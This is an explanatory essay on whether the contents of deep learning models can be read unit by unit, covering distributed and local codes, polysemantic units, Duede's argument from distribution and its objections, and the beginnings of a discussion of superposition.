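# Can the contents of a deep learning model be read unit by unit?

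## Units, contents and fine-grained models

A deep learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements. A training procedure, rather than a person, finds the rule that connects input to output by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Scientists train such models to predict how proteins fold or materials behave, and companies train them to label images and write text.

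A model that predicts the behavior of materials well presumably encodes a good deal about materials, but it is harder to say exactly what. One could go through its computing elements one at a time and try to work out what each stands for. Some people think this should work in principle but fails in practice because the model spreads its detailed knowledge over so many elements that nobody can read it off. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede set out that argument in order to reject it. Judging who is right requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what it would take for one element of a network to mean something.

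### What a unit computes

Researchers call the computing elements units, or neurons. Each unit outputs a single number, its activation. In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, the units sit in layers and numbers travel in one direction, from the input through one or more "hidden" layers to the output. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, a learned number that sets how strongly that input counts. It adds up the products, adds one more learned number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function replaces every negative sum with zero:

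a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and a is the activation. Without max(0, …) or some other nonlinear step, a stack of many layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, the brightness of two neighboring points in an image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The weight on the left point is 1, the weight on the right point is −1, and the bias is −0.2. If the left point has brightness 0.9 and the right point 0.3, the sum is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the unit outputs 0.4. If the two points are swapped, the sum is −0.8, so the output is 0. If they are equally gray, the sum is −0.2, and the output is also 0. This unit, which we will call the edge unit, is active only when the left point is brighter than the right by more than 0.2.

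We can add a mirror-image unit, with weights −1 and 1 and the same bias, and an output unit that sums the two activations. This completes a three-unit network in which each part's function is easy to describe. The network outputs 0.4 whenever the two points differ in brightness by 0.6, whichever is brighter.

That is because a person picked the numbers, whereas in a real network training sets them. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes training as an automated search for a function that approximates the unknown function behind the data. The procedure measures the model's error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes and repeats. No step requires any single unit to end up with a role that a person could name.

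### Two senses of "representation"

People routinely call deep learning models "representations", but *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* objects that the word covers two different ideas. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that the network uses in its computation. For example, the later layers use a hidden layer's activations in place of the input. In the relational sense, a representation is a model that stands for something outside itself, its target, as a map stands for a town. A network trained on melting points has functional representations as soon as it runs, but that doesn't settle whether it represents metals in the relational sense, or in how much detail.

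The functional sense can be very weak. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine learning researchers often use "representation" as a synonym for any intermediate activation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort the common usages into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also bear on the system's goals, be in a format the system could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits some research projects, but anyone who hears that a network "represents" something should ask which level the speaker means.

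The vehicle of a representation is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a unit's activation, and its content is what it represents, such as a dog's snout. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows how easily researchers conflate the two, because they use "feature" both for a property of the image and for the part of the network that detects it. "Which features does this model have?" can therefore be a question about what the model detects or about where in the network it does so. Reading a network unit by unit assumes that the vehicles are single units.

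### From fine-grained to highly idealized models

Models that represent in the relational sense differ in how much of their structure corresponds to the target. Duede illustrates the range with a linear regression and a lattice gas.

A linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others. A regression for crops might be yield = β₀ + β₁ × rainfall + β₂ × fertilizer. Each variable stands for something in the field, and β₁ is the extra yield the model predicts per unit of rain if the fertilizer stays the same. This is a fine-grained model because almost every part has a meaning in terms of the target. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, notes that linear models can grow too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole and still be readable term by term. Because the terms are added together, changing one variable while the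 others stay fixed shifts the prediction in a predictable way.

A lattice gas is a highly idealized model of a fluid. Identical particles hop between the points of a regular grid at each time step and follow a simple fixed rule when they collide. Averaged over many grid points, their motion closely resembles the flow of a real fluid. But no particle in the model corresponds to a water molecule, and water contains no grid. A physicist can learn a lot about fluids from the model, even though many of its parts correspond to nothing specific.

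A deep network's predictive success does not tell us where it belongs on the scale, because the scale does not measure accuracy. A regression may forecast badly even if every term has a clear label, and a lattice gas may predict a fluid's flow correctly without such labels for its individual particles.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, places machine learning models used in science at the idealized end of the spectrum, with the toy models of physics and economics. Duede said much the same in the original 2023 abstract. In the March 2025 revision, Duede instead writes that there is in general no good reason to believe that these models encode "locally semantically decomposable representations" of their targets, meaning representations that split into parts that each keep a stable meaning of their own. Whatever representational capacity a model has belongs largely to the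 whole. Kieval is even more skeptical and doubts that a generic network, built with hardly any theory of its target, counts as a scientific representation at all. Duede's revised wording is the most useful here because it concerns a model's parts, which people can examine.

Kieval's complaint, though, is mostly about weights, whose individual values have no evident connection to features of the target. Units can be readable even if this is true. In the edge unit, for example, the weight of −1 means nothing by itself, but the unit's response is easy to describe.

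### Local and distributed representation

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) defines distributed representations in nearly the same way, with several features active for each concept and each feature involved in many concepts, but adds the condition that the features can vary independently. It contrasts this with a "one-hot" code, in which exactly one element is active at a time and identifies the item. It also describes an intermediate case, the sparse representation, which is distributed but lets only a few elements vary at once.

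A network that must encode four animals (dog, wolf, cat and owl) needs four units under a local scheme but only two under a distributed one. In the distributed scheme, unit A could be active for dog and wolf, and unit B for dog and cat. The network then encodes dog when both units are active, wolf when only A is, cat when only B is, and owl when neither is. Hinton and colleagues describe each unit as covering a set of items, and a particular item as encoded implicitly by the overlap of the sets whose units are active.

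Unit A marks the canines and unit B marks the pets, so both have a clear meaning even though no unit here stands for "dog". Hinton and colleagues recommended sets like these, chosen so that membership in one implies something about membership in others, because the network can then store the implication in its connections.

Now suppose unit A is active for dog and owl instead, while B stays the same. Dog still turns on both units, owl turns on only A, cat turns on only B, and wolf turns on neither. The new code separates the four animals as well as the old one did, but A has lost its meaning, because "dog or owl" is not a useful category. The definition of a distributed code therefore allows both readable and unreadable units.

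A unit like the new A is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things. The essay on representation quotes Chris Olah and colleagues on a real example, a unit in an image model that responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars, with no "subtle shared feature" behind it. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. Calling the items "unrelated" is a judgment by the person describing them. The items could always have something in common that we lack a word for, so it is difficult to prove that a unit is polysemantic by listing what activates it.

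### How a network can be visible and still opaque

Anyone who has a deep network's file can print every weight and compute every activation. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel explains why this is not enough by distinguishing three things a person can know about a program.

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that take it from input to output. (Creel's "functional" has nothing to do with the functional sense of "representation".)
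- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realizes that algorithm, or how the parts and their relations bring about the result.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the computer's memory. No amount of reading the code would reveal that.

Each can be present without the others. For example, programmers may know which algorithm a climate simulation implements without being able to follow how the code as a whole implements it.

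Creel argues that slowing a computation down and checking every step would not provide structural transparency. For a large program, the checking could take longer than a human lifetime, and a person who finished would still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Neural networks are a good example because their steps are so simple. Creel observes that a researcher who had the weights could trace every unit's response to a new image and predict the classification, but would still not know why the network got the image right or to what extent each unit was responsible.

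Creel concludes that functional transparency is missing, because we know the algorithm that trained the network but not the one the network learned. Duede, applying these terms in 2022, adds that structural transparency must be missing too, since nobody can say how the weights realize an algorithm that nobody has identified. This seems right for large networks that have not been analyzed further, but it does not show that the opacity is permanent. Creel's observation is about what an observer can tell "without further analysis", and interpretability researchers do that analysis.

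### Interpreting the model and interpreting the world

Interpretation can have either of two aims. Model-directed interpretation aims to explain how the network produces its outputs, including what a given unit responds to and what would change without it. World-directed interpretation aims to use the network to learn about its target, the phenomenon it models. For example, a biologist who wants to know why a protein folds as it does is interested in individual units only as a means to understanding the protein.

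Success at the model-directed task does not automatically bring knowledge of the target. Suppose a network predicts disease from hospital scans. The sickest patients went to the hospital with the newest machine, so one of the network's units came to detect the scanner's brand. Researchers who establish this beyond doubt have learned something important about the model without learning anything new about the disease. Kieval argues more generally that interpretability methods can establish that a network uses information about some feature of the target, and that this information helps cause its accurate predictions. The methods may still not supply a representation that people can reason with to reach justified conclusions about the target.

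A model is fine-grained only in relation to its target, so the fine-grained view needs units that have a clear role in the computation, and those roles must match something in the target. If the units have no identifiable contents, no one can match them to anything.

### What it takes for a unit to mean something

If the edge unit were part of a larger vision model, a researcher who reported that it means "object boundary here" could be making any of four claims.

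The weakest is that the unit carries information about object boundaries. Its activation depends statistically on whether a boundary is present. Mutual information measures the strength of the dependence:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before one looks at the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half of all image patches contain a boundary, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A unit that is active for exactly those patches carries the full bit. If the unit is instead active half the time, and a boundary is present in 80% of the patches that activate it and 20% of those that do not, it carries about 0.28 bits. Harding turns this into a test with a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs outside its training data, the activations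 contain information about the property.

Information is easy to find in a unit's activity, but it does not determine what the unit represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of simple cells in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists traditionally regard as edge detectors. A simple cell's activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects in the world, and small elements of texture. At Level 1, the cell plausibly represents all three.

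The researcher might therefore make the stronger claim that the unit responds only to boundaries. This is false of the edge unit, which also responds to a shadow falling across a wall and to a painted stripe. "Left brighter than right" describes what it detects much better. But selectivity is always relative to the inputs tested. In a collection of photographs without shadows or stripes, the two descriptions would fit equally well.

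A third possible claim is that the network uses the unit as a sign of a boundary. A state can carry information that nothing downstream uses. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but Baker and colleagues note that the brain must process them further before that information is in a usable format. Harding proposes a counterfactual test for use, in which researchers reduce the information that the activations carry about the property, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether the system does its task worse.

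Removing information about one property from a model's activations without disturbing anything else is hard for two reasons. First, nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding asks that the intervention reduce it for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Second, the same activations usually carry information about several properties. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". The activations may encode both which nouns are singular and how the sentence parses. An intervention meant to remove the first could damage the second, and a drop in performance would then be weak evidence about either.

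Finally, the researcher may mean that the unit can misrepresent boundaries. Carrying information about boundaries is not enough to make such errors possible. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but it seems natural to say that it misrepresents where things are. Explanations of failures in language models often rely on the same idea. Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Whether or not it is true, this explanation makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect when, used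 in the normal way, it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, and they do not include selectivity. Harding takes them from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by other philosophers, applies them to a small circuit whose task involves judging whether two faces show the same expression. One internal variable correlates with sameness, and the circuit answers correctly only if that variable has the right value. When the relevant part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and this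 may help explain the wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion from this list, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so do not belong in a test for whether a state represents. It also faults the criteria for being tied to a particular task, which makes the resulting attributions less general. Perhaps a state can qualify as a representation without passing a test for error, but error is much harder to do without in showing that its content is determinate, meaning that the evidence singles out one content over its rivals. In the earlier example, the edge unit responds to a shadow with an activation of 0.4. That response is correct if the unit means "left brighter than right" but mistaken if it means "object boundary here". How later layers use the activation could decide between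 these readings, since they may treat the shadow's edge as the side of an object or merely register a change in brightness.

Meeting these criteria also doesn't show that a single unit means c. The vehicle in Harding's definitions is a pattern of activations, which is a list of numbers for each input in a task, and the definitions don't single out any one unit. In the code where unit A is active for dog and owl, each of the four animals can always be identified from the two units together, and a later layer could use them to do so. A researcher who saw only that unit A was active could not tell a dog from an owl.

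## The argument from distribution and its objections

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* sets out and rejects the argument that every unit in a distributed code may contribute something definite, even if the contribution is an odd set of things. A unit that is active for dogs and owls, for example, rules out cats and wolves. On this view, a large network could contain a very detailed account of its target that would be too tedious for anyone to assemble.

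In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Each unit in a layer stands for a set of items in the target.
2. When the network encodes a particular item, several units are active, and the item is the one that belongs to all of their sets.
3. So each unit has a content of its own, namely its set.
4. A layer may have thousands of units, and each item involves many of them, so finding out which set goes with which unit is daunting.
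5. So distribution makes it plausible that the network represents its target in fine detail. It also explains structural opacity, our inability to tell how the network's parts produce its results.

Step 2 comes from Hinton and colleagues, who called this overlap "the intersection of the sets that correspond to the active units". They extended an idea about positions in space. If each unit responds to a large zone and the zones overlap, one active unit gives only a rough position, but the region where all the active units' zones overlap can be tiny.

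If the argument worked, the opacity of a network such as ElemNet, which predicts the properties of materials, would be no reason to doubt that the network is as fine-grained as a regression. Freiesleben and colleagues also start from distribution but draw the opposite conclusion.

### A taxonomy and a four-unit code

Duede illustrates the argument with biological taxonomy. Suppose one unit is active for all vertebrates, another for mammals, another for the order Carnivora (dogs, cats, bears and their relatives) and another for the dog family. A wolf activates all four units, a cat three, a cow two and an owl one. An observer who sees all four units active can conclude that the animal belongs to the dog family.

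But in a strict taxonomy the groups nest inside one another, so their intersection is always the smallest group. Once the dog-family unit is active, the other three add no information. To single out wolves, the code would need another unit just for wolves, which would be a local representation. An intersection is narrower than every group in it only when the groups partly overlap.

In Hinton and colleagues' scheme, the patterns for all apes share a common part, and the rest of each pattern distinguishes chimpanzees from gorillas. A different but overlapping group of units could be common to all pets, so one animal can belong to several types at once. More general types take fewer units to encode.

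Here is a small code with sets that cut across each other. A 1 means that the unit is active.

| Animal | Unit 1: mammal | Unit 2: eats other animals | Unit 3: kept by people | Unit 4: flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fruit bat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Farmed salmon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Owl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Racing pigeon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 2's set is wolf, salmon and owl, and unit 4's is fruit bat, owl and pigeon. Only the owl is in both. Each of the other five animals is also the only one shared by a pair of sets, so step 2 is true of this code, and each unit has a content that anyone can understand.

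If we add a dog that activates units 1, 2 and 3, it can be identified as the only animal in all three sets. The wolf activates units 1 and 2, but the dog is now in both of those sets too, so an observer can identify the wolf only by noticing that unit 3 is off. Step 2 is therefore not quite right, because inactive units also carry information. Counting an inactive unit as "not in this set" easily fixes this, but then every unit helps encode every animal, even when the unit is off.

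### Assuming the contents in advance

The columns of the table have clear meanings because a person chose the labels before filling in the numbers. Nobody does this for a trained network. Duede objects that the argument is circular, because the conclusion in step 3 that each unit has a content is already contained in the premise in step 1 that each unit stands for something.

Shuffling the table shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose we assign the same six rows of numbers to the animals in a different order, so that units 1 and 2 are active for the cow, 1 and 3 for the owl, 1 and 4 for the salmon, 2 and 3 for the wolf, 2 and 4 for the pigeon, and 3 and 4 for the fruit bat. Each animal is still the only one in the sets of both its active units, but unit 1's set is now cow, owl and salmon, and unit 2's is cow, wolf and pigeon. There are 720 ways to assign the rows, or 30 if we ignore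 which unit is which, and all of them satisfy step 2 equally well.

(Unit 3's new set is owl, wolf and fruit bat, which one might be tempted to call "active at night". The shuffle put those three together by accident.)

A defender could reply that unit 1 still has a content, which is "cow, owl or salmon". I think this reply makes step 1 true but trivial. Any unit that is active for some inputs and not for others has a content in this sense, including the units of an untrained network with random weights. If that were enough for fine-grained representation, every network would have it before seeing any data.

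The sets are also not always definite. Hinton and colleagues simplify by assuming that units are either on or off, whereas most units today output a range of values. If a unit outputs 0.9 for a wolf, 0.5 for a dog and 0.1 for a fox, its set could contain one, two or three animals, depending on the threshold the observer chooses. As with the edge unit, even an exact set can fit two descriptions. In the original table, unit 4 could mean "flies" or "has wings", and adding an ostrich, which has wings but can't fly, would distinguish the two.

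A defender might instead appeal to composition, the view that a network builds complex contents out of simple ones, as when edges combine into shapes. Duede objects that this requires the simple parts to have contents already. The argument from distribution places the combination within a single layer, where units jointly pick out an item. It makes the same assumption, since intersecting sets does not give them a meaning any more than stacking layers does.

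A distinction made by the philosopher Ryan Nefdt helps to show where the argument goes wrong. *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (Nefdt 2020) discusses whether networks that process language build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Nefdt separates two requirements. The first is that meaningful parts must exist if parts are to determine the meaning of the whole. The second is that anyone working out the meaning of the whole from its parts must be able to identify which parts are meaningful. A large network plainly fails the second requirement. The argument from distribution depends on the assumption that the meaningful parts exist and only their identification is missing.

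Duede also objects that a scheme in which each unit has its own content looks local, not distributed. In the table, "mammal" has a unit to itself, which is what defines a local representation. Hinton raises the same puzzle in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, slides for a university course. Each neuron must represent something, so the representation must be local. He resolves this by defining "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship between two kinds of description, such as concepts and neurons, and compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving". A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the ground but not relative to the seat. Likewise, the code in the table is distributed with respect to wolves and owls and local with respect to mammals and things that fly.

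This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it requires anyone who assigns a content to each unit to say which vocabulary the code is local in. The vocabulary is a few ordinary categories for the table and phrases like "cow, owl or salmon" for the shuffled code. For a large trained network, nobody knows in advance whether a better vocabulary exists.

### Right answers from sets that mean nothing

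The argument also has a gap between steps 2 and 5. A network can get facts about its target right by intersecting sets, even if none of the sets means anything in terms of the target. Hinton and colleagues worked out an example.

Their network has three layers. The first layer encodes the letters of a written word, and the last encodes the word's meaning as a list of features, each with its own unit. The middle layer consists of "word-set" units, each active for any word in a particular set. A word-set unit sends a signal to every feature that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set. A feature unit switches on only if it receives a signal from all the active word-set units. Given "cat", several word-set units become active. Each sends signals to the features of "cat" and to many irrelevant ones, but only the features of "cat" are guaranteed to receive a signal from every active unit.

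An irrelevant feature could still get through by chance. If a proportion p of words have the feature, each set contains w words, and u word-set units are active, the probability that an irrelevant feature receives all u signals is

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1))^u

The inner term (1 − p)^(w − 1) is the probability that none of the other words in a set has the feature. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does. A false alarm requires this to happen in every active unit's set. Suppose 1% of words have the feature, each set contains 20 words and ten units are active. Each unit then has about a 17% chance of wrongly supporting the feature, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 40 million.

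The argument from distribution depends on which sets are allowed. The network must be able to decide whether a word is in a set by a simple test on the word's letters. A set might contain all the four-letter words that begin in the same way. Hinton and colleagues explicitly rule out the set of all words meaning "nice". The sets therefore group words by spelling, which is unrelated to meaning apart from a few exceptions. Yet the network retrieves the right meanings almost without error.

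The units in the middle layer would have clear contents, but those contents would be facts about spelling. If word meanings are the target, the middle layer is not fine-grained. A network that predicts the properties of materials could likewise have units that group materials by some quirk of how the researchers recorded the data.

The same chapter shows that the units a person finds easiest to read may be useless for the task. Suppose an output unit must be active for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for the non-words "weg" and "lig". The obvious code has a unit for each letter in each position. All these units are readable, and each string produces a different pattern, but no choice of weights from them to the output unit will work. Let w, i, l, e and g be the weights on the letters, and t the threshold that the output unit's total input must exceed. The two words require that w + i +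 g > t and l + e + g > t, so w + i + l + e + 2g must be more than 2t. The two non-words require that w + e + g ≤ t and l + i + g ≤ t, so the same sum must be no more than 2t. Using units for pairs of letters, such as "wi" and "le", makes the problem solvable. These units are still readable, but the example shows that a network's units have to suit the next layer's computation, whether or not a person finds them easy to read.

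### What opacity is evidence of

The argument's last step is appealing because it seems to explain why networks are opaque. If a network had rich contents spread over many units, we would expect it to be opaque, so its opacity can seem to be evidence that it has such contents.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The following example, which is the present author's and not Duede's, uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 networks. In 40 of them the units have determinate contents, and in the other 60 they do not. Researchers try to read all 100 and fail with 90% of each kind. That makes 36 failures among the networks with contents and 54 among those without. If we know only that a network defeated the researchers, the probability that its units have contents is

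36 / (36 + 54) = 0.4

This is the same as before anyone tried. The opacity has told us nothing, because it was equally likely either way.

Failed attempts to read the units may even count slightly against their having determinate contents. If they have none, there is nothing to read, so we might expect every attempt to fail. The probability that they have contents is then 36 / (36 + 60) = 0.375, slightly lower than at the start. Opacity would support hidden contents only if networks with contents were more opaque than networks without them, and it is hard to think why they would be.

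In the first version of the example, a successful reading is no more informative than a failed one. Researchers "read" 4 of the 40 networks with contents and 6 of the 60 without, perhaps because someone always finds a plausible label, as with the owl, the wolf and the fruit bat. A network they managed to read would still have only a 40% chance of having contents. Success would raise that chance only if networks with contents passed the researchers' test more often than networks without them.

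Nefdt reaches a similar result about language. If we cannot tell which parts matter in a network, we cannot decide whether it builds meanings from parts. Good performance doesn't settle the question either. Nefdt borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which two systems handle the same 100 sentences. One stores each sentence separately, while the other stores parts and rules for combining them. Nobody could tell the systems apart on those 100 sentences, but the one with parts and rules could also handle a new sentence.

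Step 4 also misplaces the difficulty. Finding the set of inputs that activate a unit is easy, at least among the available inputs. One can run each input through the network once and record every unit it activates. Describing what the inputs in a set have in common is much harder, and some sets may have no common feature to describe.

### When every unit takes part in every content

Duede considers another way to understand distribution, on which no unit has a set of its own. Instead, every unit takes part in every content, and contents belong only to whole patterns of activity. The comparison is with Fourier analysis, a method for writing a curve as a sum of waves:

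f(x) = a₀ + a₁ cos x + b₁ sin x + a₂ cos 2x + b₂ sin 2x + …

Each wave runs along the whole length of the curve, so each of the numbers a₀, a₁, b₁ and so on affects the curve almost everywhere. For example, the curve f(x) = 3 + 2 cos x + cos 2x has height 6 at x = 0, 2 at x = π/2 and 2 at x = π. Removing the last wave changes all three heights, to 5, 3 and 1. None of the numbers in the formula stands for the height at any one point.

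The early literature allows both ways of understanding distributed representation. Hinton and colleagues suggest treating each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of an item, which fits the view that units have contents of their own. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton are more cautious in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a chapter in the same book. They write that the units might correspond to basic concepts, or that "they may have no particular meaning as individuals".

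Their example is a small network that connects the sight of an object with its smell. Four sight units have the activations (+1, −1, −1, +1) for a rose and (−1, +1, −1, +1) for a grilled steak. Four smell units should respond with (−1, −1, +1, +1) to the rose and (−1, +1, +1, −1) to the steak. Every unit has a nonzero activation for both objects, so it makes no sense to ask which one is the rose unit.

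This defense of fine-grained representation concedes a lot, though, because a fine-grained model needs meaningful parts, and contents that belong only to whole patterns don't supply them. The Fourier comparison suggests a possible answer, because each number in a Fourier sum contributes to the whole curve and still has a definite meaning. For example, a₂ measures how strongly the curve rises and falls twice per cycle, rather than its height at a particular point. An acoustic engineer can use numbers like it to identify the overtones of a sound.

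In the present author's view, there is a narrow answer to the objection. Fourier numbers are readable because the waves are fixed in advance. The wave that goes with a₂ is the same for every curve, and we know it before we see the data. A hidden unit has no such fixed pattern. Training sets what it responds to and how it affects later layers, along with everything else in the network. If units did have contents of the Fourier kind, researchers would have to discover the equivalent of the waves before they could read them.

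### Would retraining change the contents?

Duede objects that if every unit takes part in every content, any retraining would change the contents. New examples alter the weights throughout the network, so a unit whose role depends on all the others would no longer have the same role.

The example of the rose and the steak shows what does change. McClelland and colleagues set each weight to a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects. In a network that has learned only the rose, the weights into the first smell unit are −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25. Multiplying these by the rose's sight pattern and summing gives −1, the correct value. In a network that has learned only the steak, the weights into the same unit are +0.25, −0.25, +0.25 and −0.25.

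The rose network can also learn the steak if we add the two sets of weights together. The weights into the first smell unit become 0, 0, +0.5 and −0.5. All four have changed, and the first two sight units no longer affect this smell unit. The same thing happens to the other three smell units, so all 16 weights in the network are different. But the rose still produces −1 at the first smell unit, because 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × (+1) = −1, and the other smell units also respond to it exactly as before. So learning about steak changed what each unit does without changing what the network encodes about roses.

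This example is unusually simple because the two sight patterns don't interfere with each other, and because they are inputs, which learning cannot alter. In a deep network, retraining also changes the patterns in the hidden layers.

Hinton and colleagues tested something closer to this in a simulation of the word-meaning network, with 20 words and 20 word-set units. Every unit helped to encode many words. After training, they added random noise to every connection to or from the word-set units, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the damaged network, it recovered much faster than it had first learned. When they left a few words out of the retraining, performance on those words also improved substantially, even though words and meanings were paired at random and the retrained words held no clue to the omitted ones. They argued that all the weights help to encode the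 retrained words, so practice on those words removes noise from every weight. Retraining had wide effects, as Duede's objection predicts, but here they helped to restore what the network had encoded before.

Even if Duede is right that the contents of units would usually differ after retraining, I do not think it follows that the trained network has no such contents now. The contents of a regression, which is Duede's own example of a fine-grained model, can change in the same way. If we add temperature to the crop model and fit it again, the number in front of rainfall now means the extra yield when temperature stays the same as well as fertilizer. The new variable changes the meaning of every other term, but nobody would say that the terms in the old model were meaningless.

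The objection has more force against the claim that unit contents reflect the target. Two training runs on the same data might produce equally accurate networks that both encode all six animals, one with the readable code and the other with the shuffled code. The animals were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain why the codes differ. A researcher who found the unit for mammals in the first network would have learned something true about that network, but could not conclude that any network that succeeds at the task must separate mammals from other animals.

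Some differences between training runs don't change what the network computes. If two hidden units in a layer swap places along with their weights, the network produces exactly the same outputs. A content found in unit 4 after one run and in unit 17 after another has therefore not disappeared, and a test of whether contents survive retraining has to look for the same response anywhere in the layer.

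### The appeal to brains

A defender can also point out that brains seem to work this way. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* (2020), a review article, describes representations in the brain as patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Brains also relearn constantly, yet people still represent the world in great detail. The defender can therefore argue that distribution and relearning shouldn't count against an artificial network either.

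Duede's distinction between two senses of "representation" provides an answer. A pattern of neural activity is a representation in the functional sense because it plays a part in how the brain processes information. The fine-grained view requires representation in the relational sense, which the brain's use of population codes does not establish. The brain is also not a settled case to argue from. According to Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, neuroscientists use the word "representation" broadly and without controversy, but the concept is highly controversial in philosophy of mind and cognitive science.

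Brains may represent the world in full relational detail, but if the review is right, those contents belong to patterns across many neurons. The comparison would then suggest that an artificial network has contents at the level of patterns, even if its individual units have none.

### The 2025 restatement

In the abstract revised in March 2025, Duede says that deep learning models' capacity to represent is "largely global" and does not split into "stable, local subrepresentations". Duede recommends studying this global character. In the earlier abstract, Duede described the models as highly idealized, a description the revision drops, and recommended studying how their representations are idealized. In both versions, Duede holds that the models represent their targets in the relational sense.

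The restatement is also more careful, because it claims only that we have no good reason to believe in local contents, which is weaker than claiming that there are none. The argument supports only the weaker claim. Single units may have contents even if someone argues for them badly, and showing that step 1 is an assumption doesn't show that it is false.

"Stable" in the new abstract could mean that a part keeps its meaning when the network is retrained, or that it does so from one input to the next within one trained network. The regression shows that a model can be readable without the first kind of stability, but reading it is harder without the second. If a unit stood for mammals when the input was a large animal and for flight when it was a small one, a researcher who saw the unit active would need to know the rest of the activity pattern to interpret it.

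"Global" could also mean several things. Hinton and colleagues described their own scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected a system to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed codes inside each module. In such a network, researchers could find out what each module was for even if they couldn't read its individual units. Evidence against contents in single units therefore does not by itself show that only the network as a whole represents anything.

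The way people design a network might give a better reason to expect it to have contents. Kieval lists distribution, nonlinear steps, many layers and the huge number of weights as obstacles to interpreting a network's individual parts. But Kieval argues that when modelers build well-founded theory about the target into a network's design, they gain some reason to think that what it learns corresponds to real structure, even if the precise contents remain inaccessible. Only some networks have such a design, so this evidence could favor one network over another. Distribution cannot do this, since the readable animal code and the shuffled one are equally distributed.

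## How many contents fit into a given number of units

A layer of 100 units can encode 100 items if each item has its own unit. If each item instead uses a different group of five active units, the same layer can encode 75,287,520 items, the number of ways to choose five units from 100. If each unit can be on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Representing 75,287,520 items takes 75,287,520 units under a local scheme, but only 27 under a scheme that uses every on-off pattern. This difference is the main reason to expect distributed codes in trained networks. A network that writes English has to distinguish far more names, places and turns of phrase than it has units in a layer, so it can't give each one its own unit.

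A local layer can encode any combination of its items, but the five-unit scheme becomes ambiguous when several items are present at once. Two items with no units in common turn on ten units, and 126 different pairs of items would turn on the same ten, so the active units don't show which pair is present. Such a code has to leave most of its patterns unused unless items seldom appear together.

A large capacity also doesn't show that any content is present. A hundred coins can lie in 2¹⁰⁰ ways without encoding anything. An untrained layer with random weights already gives almost every photograph its own pattern of activations. If each activation is stored in 16 bits, a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states both before and after training. Counting patterns gives an upper limit on how many things a layer could distinguish, but it doesn't show what any unit stands for.

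### Superposition

Superposition is a more specific proposal about how networks use this room. It is one kind of distributed representation, in which contents belong to directions instead of units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to 2016 work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate it clearly in trained networks, in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

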